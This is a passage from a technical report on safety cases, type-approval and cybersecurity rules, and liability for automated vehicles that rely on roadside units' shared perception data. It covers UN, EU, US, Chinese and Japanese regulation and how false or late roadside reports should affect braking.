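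Hawkins explains that ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to tell the team responsible for the surrounding system about any conditions in which an AI system doesn't meet its safety requirements. Inside a car company, this means telling another department, but the developers of a roadside unit would need to tell every manufacturer whose cars use its data. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't require them to do that.

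### A validation with roadside data alone

SUNRISE, a European research project, created a framework for producing safety-case evidence. Its users define scenarios, run them in suitable test environments and assess the results in a safety argument. *Safety Validation of Connected Autonomous Driving Systems in Urban Intersections* (Ali, Warsemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to an automated Renault Zoe. The car had a stored map and accurate satellite positioning but no cameras, LiDAR or radar, so it perceived its surroundings only through roadside data.

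Ali and colleagues first simulated five scenarios with many combinations of speed, distance and delay. They then chose one demanding case from each scenario for a hybrid test, generally the case with the most abrupt change in acceleration. In these tests, a real car drove on a track and received messages from a real roadside unit, but the other vehicles were simulated.

| Scenario | Case in the hybrid test | Result |
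|---|---|---|
| Traffic light turns red | 10 km/h, at the stop line | stopped abruptly |
| Light turns green during braking | below 20 km/h | accelerated again |
| Traffic-light message arrives late | 30 km/h, 1 s delay | stopped, with harder braking |
| Vehicle with priority appears | 40 km/h, 10 m away | stopped |
| Waiting vehicle pulls out without priority | 20 km/h, 10 m away | minor collision |

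The simulation and the hybrid tests agreed to within 2 km/h on the car's speed and 3 m on its distance at the start of each event, but the final stopping positions differed by 2.1 m for the vehicle with priority and 3.7 m for the one that pulled out. A simulation with errors of this size couldn't support a claim that the car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian.

In the simulations, the car also ran red lights in two situations. It ran one from 45 m away at 50 km/h when the amber phase lasted 3 seconds, because its software assumed 5 seconds. It also ran one when the message was 2 seconds late. Ali and colleagues left the 2-second delay out of the hybrid tests because they were studying comfort in that scenario. A safety case would need to include this result, because it shows that the car can't tolerate a 2-second delay.

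Ali and colleagues called the collision unavoidable and regarded all five scenarios as successfully validated. Yet they reported that the car avoided a collision in three of four runs of this scenario, which is hard to reconcile with "unavoidable". A car at 20 km/h that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 5.9 m, so the collision probably happened because the car recognised the conflict too late. The safety case should set its pass criteria before the test, because a car can hardly fail if its manufacturer can call a collision acceptable afterwards.

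None of the tests included an attack or false data, and the obstacles were all vehicles. The roadside unit sent 25 CPMs per second, although the European standard's default maximum is ten. The average delay of up to 142 ms applied to messages from the car to the simulator, not to the object reports that made the car brake. The study provides useful evidence about delayed traffic-light messages, but none about lost messages, or about whether the car would recognize a false report of a pedestrian or respond to it without causing harm. It also covered only five scenarios, while a full assessment can require tens of thousands, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

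### When someone else owns the sensor

The safety case is difficult mainly because the car maker doesn't control the unit's sensors, software or maintenance. Even a unit that works properly and sends true data may be unsuitable. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) gives the example of a sensor designed for adaptive cruise control, which measures objects ahead well but may have blind spots to the side. Its data may be good enough for keeping a distance but not for keeping a lane. 5GAA concludes that responsibility should stay as close as possible to whoever performs the action. For unneeded braking, that is the car and its manufacturer.

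One remedy is a contract that sets minimum performance for the unit. This works best on closed sites where infrastructure controls driverless cars, which is called automated vehicle marshalling. *Automated Vehicle Marshalling* (Schiegg, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to control vehicles wirelessly with guaranteed functional safety. SAE's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026) sets functional and performance requirements, and the German car industry's specification, VDA's *Automated Valet Parking*, has separate requirements for the vehicle and the operator.

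Pandey and colleagues apply this division to a delivery depot, assigning obstacle detection and emergency braking to the van and monitoring of the whole site to the infrastructure. The infrastructure's sensing needs only ordinary quality management below 10 mph if people are kept out, but ASIL C at up to 25 mph if pedestrians can walk anywhere. The van's obstacle detection needs at most ASIL B, partly because the van can brake automatically without the infrastructure. That reasoning is circular, because the automatic braking depends on the same obstacle detection. None of the eight hazards in the analysis involves an attacker.

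A city street is more like the depot with unrestricted pedestrians, except that no single operator controls everything. A car maker could agree with one city on position error, calibration intervals and notice of software updates, but it would then have to do the same with the next city. A contract also can't prevent a breach, and the car may detect one only when it encounters the faulty unit.

Another remedy is for senders to report the quality of their data in each message. CPMs already contain accuracy estimates and can contain a score for whether an object exists. 5GAA notes that they lack the results of error monitoring and the health of the components that produced the data. It prefers that a sender with a problem keep sending and include this information, so that the receiver can decide what to do with the data. This would help with a dirty LiDAR if the unit detects the dirt, but not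 with a hostile sender, which can falsely report that its components are healthy.

5GAA also proposes that approval authorities check a vehicle's sensing and issue a certificate of its capabilities, which the vehicle would send to others. A roadside unit doesn't go through vehicle approval, so another body would have to certify it. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*, go further with conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. An expert checks the safety argument in advance and certifies a guarantee that applies only under stated conditions. The systems check those conditions automatically when they meet. For the roadside unit, such a certificate might contain:

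position error below 0.5 m IF calibration is current AND visibility exceeds 100 m AND clock error is below 10 ms

If fog reduces visibility to 60 m, the guarantee no longer holds, and the car uses a weaker one or ignores the unit. The original paper, from 2015, used the example of tractors and farm implements and described the method as not yet mature. By 2024, the method's developers had worked on it for more than ten years, according to *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024). It is unclear whether any road authority issues such certificates for roadside sensors. An intruder who controls the unit could also falsify the visibility reading, so the guarantee covers faults much better than attacks.

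The car maker can also assume nothing about the sender and limit the effect any report can have. The table compares this remedy with the others.

| Remedy | Inaccurate sensor | Unannounced change | Hostile sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | sets a limit that tests can check | forbids it but can't prevent it | little protection |
| Quality fields | reveal it if the unit notices | reveal it if the unit notices | attacker can falsify them |
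| Conditional certificate | withdraws the guarantee if a condition fails | can withdraw it if the version is a condition | attacker can falsify the conditions |
| Assume nothing | limits the harm | limits the harm | limits the harm |

Only the last remedy works against all three problems, so the safety case should be based on it. With this remedy, however, the car can't brake hard for a real pedestrian whom the unit reports late. At a few well-maintained junctions, a contract and a conditional certificate might justify stronger braking. The manufacturer would then need separate evidence about attacks, because an attacker could still break into a well-maintained unit.

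### Multiplying the risk of an attack

It is tempting to express the danger from attacks as one number. Suppose another version of the car brakes fully whenever a roadside unit reports a pedestrian. An analyst might estimate 10⁻⁴ hostile encounters per hour of driving. Of those attacks, 90% succeed in adding a false pedestrian, the checks miss 20% of the successful ones, and 40% of the missed ones lead to danger, for example because another car is close behind:

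10⁻⁴ × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour

All four inputs are illustrative. For 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, the result is about 26 dangerous events a year.

The weakest input is the rate of hostile encounters. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour gives this fleet an average of one encounter a day. But if an intruder takes over a unit on a busy road and 200 of the cars pass it in one day, the fleet has 200 encounters that day. With the other factors unchanged, 14 of them would lead to danger. A past failure rate can be a reasonable guide to how often worn components will fail, but years without an attack would not have predicted these encounters, because attackers choose when to act and may pick the day when they can do the most damage.

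The other factors aren't independent either. The correct product is

P(success) × P(missed, given success) × P(danger, given success and missed)

and a capable attacker can influence all three. In Tao and colleagues' tests, an attack that chose its location carefully raised the share of added objects that CAD missed from 16.5% to 68%. If the attacker also waits until another car is close behind, the share that leads to danger might rise from 40% to 90%. The result is then 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly eight times the first estimate. The factors can also move in opposite directions. The attackers who evaded PoseGuard had to accept a lower success rate in return.

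Analysts using security standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 rate how feasible an attack is rather than how likely it is, so they can assess attacks that nobody has tried. But because a feasibility rating isn't a probability, they can't add it to a hardware failure rate.

The last three factors are still useful for comparing designs. Multiplied together, they give a 7.2% chance of danger per hostile encounter (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4). If the car is only allowed to slow gently, the share of missed attacks that lead to danger should be far below 40%, however often attacks occur. The manufacturer controls that part of the risk, and track tests can measure it.

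### One argument or two

The best reason for a single argument is that some decisions affect both safety and security. Suppose someone finds a flaw that lets intruders into the roadside units. The security team wants to install a fix today, but the safety team wants to repeat the detection tests first, because new software may change what the units detect. If the authorities revoke the units' certificates instead, every car in the area loses the data at once. With separate arguments, each team might assume that the other has dealt with the consequences. DIN lists the ISO working group revising ISO/TS 5083 as covering both subjects.

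However, a combined document would be hard to maintain. Security evidence can become outdated when someone discovers a new vulnerability, while a braking test stays valid until the car or its operating conditions change. The manufacturer may also need to show the safety evidence to cities and other partners without revealing how to break into its cars. And if the document gave a single risk score, people might multiply attack estimates and failure rates as though they were the same kind of number.

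It is probably better to make separate safety and security arguments under one top claim, with a shared list of the assumptions that each takes from the other. If the safety argument assumes that nobody can falsify a roadside report, it fails when someone publishes a tool for doing so, and the car should stop using the data until the manufacturer has a new argument. If it assumes only that a false report can't make the car slow to below 30 km/h or decelerate at more than 2 m/s², it still holds after the tool is published, provided that the attacker can't also change the software that enforces those limits.

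## Meeting vehicle approval and cybersecurity rules

A manufacturer with a finished safety case still needs permission to sell the car. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, this permission is called type approval. An authority assesses one type of vehicle, and the manufacturer can then sell identical ones without having each assessed separately. Most of the rules cover only the car, though they could also cover the roadside unit that sends it object lists and the lists themselves.

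### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules are in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's type approvals. The other text, a global technical regulation, falls under a parallel 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States, Canada and China. This second text doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Countries that voted for it must put it through their own law-making process, but they can still decide against adopting it.

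No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that it relies more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer meets the main duties in roughly this order:

1. **Safety management system.** The manufacturer shows an auditor that it has working processes for keeping the driving system safe throughout its life.
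2. **Testing.** It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that its simulation tools are credible.
3. **Safety case.** It uses this evidence to argue that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk.
4. **Confirmatory tests.** The approval authority checks selected claims for itself.
5. **Monitoring and reporting.** After sale, the manufacturer tracks how the vehicles perform and reports incidents. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data.

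The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This standard is demanding but vague when applied to the street scene, because a competent driver has no roadside LiDAR and would have to slow down for the van.

Regulation No. 185 can take effect on 30 January 2027 at the earliest, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it yet. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, while CLEPA, in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), expected late 2026 or early 2027.

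### What the UN regulation omits

The drafting group's May 2026 list of topics for future work, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "connectivity considerations" among the items that the first versions of both texts do not address. The list doesn't define connectivity, but a manufacturer shouldn't expect No. 185 to specify how inaccurate or late a CPM may be, or which senders a car may trust.

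The general duties still apply. If a car relies on a roadside unit to detect pedestrians, a safety argument covering the whole driving task needs evidence about that unit. Approval authorities could reasonably ask for this evidence, but each would have to decide how much is enough.

Definitions are missing even for more familiar kinds of outside support. No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*.

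A guidance document will explain how to apply both texts without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the responsible working party, at its September 2026 session, sent a revised draft to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. The first applicants may therefore have to work from a draft. The topics in the published summaries include safety cases, simulation and failures, but not shared perception.

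Three proposals for the guidance, all summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would still affect a car that uses shared data. The European Commission proposed letting authorities run confirmatory tests in simulation, and inside or outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. An authority could then test how the car responds to a false report of a pedestrian without using a test track. SAE proposed that manufacturers analyse the root cause of any collision during testing, which for this car would mean keeping the messages it received. SAE also proposed judging performance problems after sale by their frequency and severity. One needless stop caused by a false report might then not count as an unreasonable risk, even if it was the first sign of an attack.

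A successor to the drafting group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It is unclear when the new group will take up connectivity.

### Cybersecurity approval

UN Regulation No. 155 covers cyberattacks and already applies to all new cars sold in the EU. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each type of vehicle, it must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. At least once a year, it must report the attacks it has observed to the approval authority.

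The risk assessment must consider how the vehicle interacts with external systems, so it has to include the roadside unit as a possible source of attacks. This doesn't make the unit itself subject to approval. Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, with a mitigation for each. Several of the threats involve false or missing messages.

| Threat in Annex 5 | Example in the street scene | Listed mitigation | Remaining gap |
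|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | an outsider poses as the roadside unit | verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | an outsider with stolen keys passes |
| Sybil attack | one car poses as several witnesses | protect stored cryptographic keys | a car may misuse its own valid certificates |
| Information from an untrusted source | an unknown device reports a pedestrian | verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | a certified sender may be wrong |
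| Malicious V2X messages | a certified unit reports a false pedestrian | verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | the false report passes |
| Blocked messages between vehicles | a jammer suppresses a true report | detect denial of service and recover | the car may have to drive on without the report |

The annex gives CAMs and DENMs as examples of V2X messages that could be malicious. It doesn't mention CPMs, but a false CPM clearly belongs in the same category. The listed mitigation usually means a signature check, which doesn't stop false messages from a certified sender.

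If a listed mitigation is insufficient for a risk, Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to use another suitable one. For a false pedestrian in the shared data, that could be a cross-check or a limit on braking. But the regulation sets no detection rate, false alarm rate or maximum deceleration, so one authority might accept a signature check while another requires closed-loop attack tests.

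Authorities share information with each other, which may reduce such differences. According to a guidance document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority must upload its cybersecurity information to a shared platform at least 14 days before granting its first approval under No. 155, and other authorities can comment. The same applies when it changes its assessment methods.

No. 155 also makes false data from other cars less likely. A new car that sends CPMs needs approval too, so its manufacturer has to protect its keys and software against tampering, including by the owner. The regulation covers the sending car's security, but not whether its LiDAR can detect a pedestrian at 15 m.

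### Software updates

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a similar certificate for how a manufacturer manages software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. The vehicle must verify that an update is genuine and install it only when it is safe to do so.

An identification number links the installed software to its approval. Retraining the network that merges the car's own data with shared data creates a new version. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, such a version needs renewed testing, assessment and a controlled update. The manufacturer can't let the network learn from traffic while the car is driving.

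UN Regulation No. 156 covers only changes inside the car. A city could retrain the detector in its roadside unit overnight without involving the approval authority, and the car's software and its identification number would stay the same.

Roadside units fall outside all three UN regulations because the underlying treaty, the 1958 agreement, covers only wheeled vehicles and the equipment and parts that can be fitted to them or used on them. The authority can examine how a car depends on a LiDAR mounted on a lamp post, but there is no approval for the LiDAR itself that its owner could apply for or the authority could withdraw.

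### EU approval for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates No. 185, allows approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: within a defined area, on a fixed route and for automated parking. For the first two, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU.

This regulation deals with outside equipment more directly than the available descriptions of No. 185 suggest. The manufacturer must:

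- declare any off-board infrastructure that the vehicle needs;
- analyse what happens if the infrastructure fails, lacks maintenance or loses its connection;
- describe the necessary checks and maintenance in the operating manual, including for outside perception sensors.

The authority's own checks must also include scenarios such as connection problems and faults in off-board systems. None of these requirements sets a limit for position error, delay or missed pedestrians.

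The rules for hidden pedestrians don't reward shared perception either. An automated vehicle must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at any speed up to 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. In the street scene, the car that holds 50 km/h and first detects the pedestrian at 15 m hits them at 29 km/h:

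50 − 29 = 21 km/h

It therefore meets this requirement without slowing for the van or using any shared data. The regulation also requires anticipatory driving around hidden road users, but does not quantify it.

Suppose a manufacturer makes a working link to the roadside unit one of the vehicle's operating conditions. When the link fails, the vehicle is outside its approved conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². A jammer could then stop every such vehicle on the street. It is safer to get approval for a vehicle that can continue at a lower speed without the data.

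The regulation also suggests an overall safety target, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The illustrative car that brakes fully for every roadside report had 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour from attacks. To stay within the target, at most

10⁻⁷ / (7.2 × 10⁻⁶) = 1.4%

of these events could be fatal, even if nothing else ever killed anyone. This is another reason to limit braking, though the attack rate behind the estimate is too uncertain to prove compliance or the lack of it.

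It is unclear how the EU will combine this regulation with No. 185. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), EU law can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules.

### The rules for automated car parks

The EU's most specific rules on perception from outside the vehicle apply to parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect in March 2026 and removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking. It explicitly allows external sensors to help drive the car at up to 30 km/h.

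If the parking system relies on information from outside the vehicle, the rules require that information to be available, compatible and secure during operation. The vehicle manufacturer is solely responsible for compliance, including for this outside information, even if another company runs the car park.

In the required practical tests, testers cover a sensor, interrupt its data connection, cut the wireless link and create a critical fault in the infrastructure. They also check that the car refuses to start when the infrastructure's information is unsuitable. The wireless link test sets no time limit for the car to recognise that the link has gone, although a car at 30 km/h travels 8.3 m every second. The authority sets the pass criteria, so it can add a time limit.

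None of the tests uses false data that looks normal, so a hacked sensor that reports an empty lane could defeat a system that had passed them all. But the authority may request extra scenarios, and a manufacturer that has already tested false reports should offer the results. It has strong reason to do so because some of these cars can detect a person only through shared data.

The same amendment changed a rule that applies to all three uses, so the manufacturer must now make safety arrangements with any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying its driving system, including service providers where relevant. This could cover a company that sells roadside detections to the manufacturer, but is less likely to cover a city that broadcasts them free to everyone.

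### EU rules for the sender

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. It excludes vehicles and parts that fall under the EU's vehicle safety regulation, but generally covers roadside units. Since September 2026, their manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other duties, such as secure design and security updates, apply from December 2027. The NIS2 Directive requires many operators of intelligent transport systems to manage cybersecurity risks.

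These laws make it harder to break into a unit, but they don't require its detector to be accurate, and a secure unit can still miss objects when a tree blocks its LiDAR.

The EU's AI Act might eventually address accuracy, but its requirements for high-risk systems have no direct effect on vehicles until the EU writes them into vehicle approval rules. A roadside detector could itself be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, and its provider would then have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It is debatable whether a unit that only informs passing cars belongs in that category. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them, so a buyer should check when they now apply.

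The EU's directive on intelligent transport systems, revised in 2023, supports common specifications and a shared certificate system for cooperative services, but it doesn't require manufacturers to send CPMs or act on them.

### The United States

American manufacturers don't apply for type approval. They certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order a recall if a vehicle doesn't comply or has a dangerous defect. NHTSA has studied how 81 of these standards could apply to automated vehicles. No standard sets a minimum performance for automated perception, whether the data come from the car or from elsewhere. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

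In 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring new cars to broadcast their position and speed over V2X and to report misbehaviour. It withdrew the proposal in 2023, partly because the radio spectrum and the technology had changed. The proposal concerned messages about a car's own movement, so even if adopted, it wouldn't have covered lists of detected pedestrians.

In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave more than half of the 5.9 GHz band, previously reserved for road safety, to Wi-Fi and similar uses. It kept 30 MHz for V2X and in 2024 adopted final rules for cellular V2X, with a transition period for older radios. These rules govern how devices transmit and do not address whether the transmitted data is true.

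The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 bans certain connectivity and automated driving software with links to China or Russia from model year 2027, and connectivity hardware with such links from model year 2030. The rule could exclude a compromised supplier, but it does not protect against a car owner who alters an approved system. It also does not cover roadside units.

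NHTSA has more influence after a crash. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) sought to extend a reduced version of this requirement for three years. If false shared data caused only needless braking, the incident would normally not be reported under this requirement.

NHTSA also invited public comments on the global technical regulation and how it might relate to future domestic action. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would set national rules for automated driving. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require a safety case. It is unclear whether any has become law. For now, a manufacturer should plan for self-certification and the permits that individual states require.

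### China and Japan

China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like No. 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment, but it also sets specific technical requirements and tests. One requirement is that a car communicating by V2X with other vehicles, roadside units or mobile devices must check that their certificates are valid. As with No. 155, a false list from a unit with a valid certificate would still pass.

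China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721, followed on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't. China's industry ministry had announced that its national rules would be more detailed than the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

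China also has numerical requirements for roadside sensing, in the standard that Yao Danya cited. Together, these rules address the car, the sender and the message's certificate. But a roadside unit that met the detection requirement in a test could still miss pedestrians later, and neither vehicle standard makes the unit's operator responsible for telling car makers if this happens.

Japan applies UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156 and can apply No. 185 once it takes effect. Its vehicle law has covered automated driving equipment since 2020, and the transport ministry approves each system for stated driving conditions. Since April 2023, an operator of a driverless service has also needed a permit from the local public safety commission. The permit is for a particular service, so the commission can examine the roadside equipment along its route, which a type-approval authority rarely does. Japan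 has no general performance requirement for the data that roadside equipment sends to private cars.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Rule and status | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | No. 185, in force from 30 January 2027 at the earliest | automated vehicles | accuracy and security of outside data |
| UN | Nos. 155 and 156, in force | the vehicle's cybersecurity and updates | false data from certified senders, changes to roadside units |
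| EU | Regulation 2022/1426, in force | driverless vehicles and their need for infrastructure | error limits for shared data |
| EU | Regulation 2026/481, in force | automated parking, including outside sensors | tests with false data |
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act, partly in force | security of roadside units | accuracy of their detections |
| United States | self-certification, in force | vehicles, mainly through recalls | roadside units and messages |
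| United States | connected-vehicle rule, from model year 2027 | certain Chinese and Russian technology in cars | all other sources of false data |
| China | GB 44495, in force for new types | vehicle cybersecurity and V2X certificates | false data from certified senders |
| China | GB 44721, for new types from July 2027 | Level 3 and 4 vehicles | performance of roadside units in service |
| Japan | vehicle approval and operating permit, in force | the vehicle and the particular driverless service | a common standard for shared data |

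### Whether to regulate shared perception now

The gaps in the table could be a reason for binding rules on shared perception, or a sign that regulators are right to wait. The classic argument for a mandate, which NHTSA made in 2017, is that a car that broadcasts mainly helps other cars. The first buyers therefore pay for equipment that brings them little benefit, and voluntary adoption may never get far. Sharing detected objects has the same problem. Binding rules would also spare manufacturers from negotiating limits on position error and maintenance intervals with every city. China's ministry favours detailed national requirements for automated driving generally, and 5GAA wants approval authorities to certify what a vehicle's sensors can detect.

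The main argument for waiting is that regulators have chosen technologies too early before. The common rules for cooperative systems that the European Commission adopted in 2019 were built around Wi-Fi-based radio. 5GAA, which promotes cellular V2X, campaigned against them, and the EU's member states rejected them. By the time NHTSA withdrew its own proposal, the American industry had largely moved away from the radio system it was based on. A rule written today for one kind of feature map could become outdated just as quickly.

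Industry statements on the UN rules do not clearly favour waiting. CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, praises the rules for being technology-neutral. AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Neither position excludes a binding limit on errors. For example, "Report a pedestrian at the kerb to within 0.5 m" is a performance requirement that a manufacturer could meet with LiDAR, radar or cameras.

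Whether to set a rule now depends on what it would require. A mandatory detection rate for attacks would be premature, because the measured rate depends on which attacks are in the test. Adaptive attacks largely evaded PoseGuard, for example, so a cross-check could pass an official test and still fail against a later attack. Rules for feature maps should wait too, since the industry hasn't agreed on a format.

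Regulators could already require cars to limit their response to unconfirmed reports, roadside operators to announce software changes, and both to store the messages involved in an incident. These measures don't depend on which radio or neural network is used. They would cost money, particularly for small cities, and a single braking limit might be too cautious for a well-maintained junction. Regulators could allow exceptions where a manufacturer has evidence to support stronger braking.

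### Liability for a false roadside report

Type approval doesn't decide who pays after a crash. Suppose a roadside unit falsely reports a pedestrian, an automated car brakes fully, and the car behind hits it. An attacker who caused the false report would be liable almost everywhere, but victims can rarely count on the attacker being identified or having enough money to compensate them.

EU liability law is clearest for the car's manufacturer. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, without proof of negligence. When a court judges whether a car is defective, it must consider cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the car. If a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage,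 that doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

A car that brakes fully for one unconfirmed report would probably be defective under this test, since false reports are foreseeable. A car that slows gently would be much easier to defend. If the roadside unit was defective, its manufacturer could be liable alongside the car's. Whether the city that runs the unit must pay depends on national law, and few such cases have reached the courts.

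The victim can usually get compensation faster through motor insurance. In Germany, the registered keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries caused by its operation even without fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the unit's operator. The following driver might receive less compensation for driving only one second behind. In Britain, the insurer of an approved automated vehicle also pays first and seeks to recover the money later.

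Japan also places liability first on the person who operates the vehicle for their own benefit, who can escape it only under strict conditions. A public body may be liable for a defect in a public facility such as a road, and a roadside unit could count as such a facility. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle pays first if the vehicle is at fault, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was the cause. China has no equally clear national rule on liability for false roadside data.

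In the United States, the outcome depends mostly on state law. The victim could sue the manufacturer for a defective design, or the vehicle's operator for negligence. A claim against a city may fail because public bodies often have partial immunity. A contract between the manufacturer and the city could divide the cost between them, but wouldn't normally take away the victim's claim.

Wherever the crash happens, anyone who wants to recover money from the roadside unit's operator needs proof that the unit's report was false. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a driverless vehicle to record events such as emergency braking, collisions and system failures, with a time stamp accurate to one second. The required data don't include received messages. A roadside unit may send ten object lists in one second, so the time stamp alone may not be enough to identify the list the car acted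 on. The manufacturer should therefore store the signed lists, the car's own detections and the reason it braked, or it may have to pay for another party's error.
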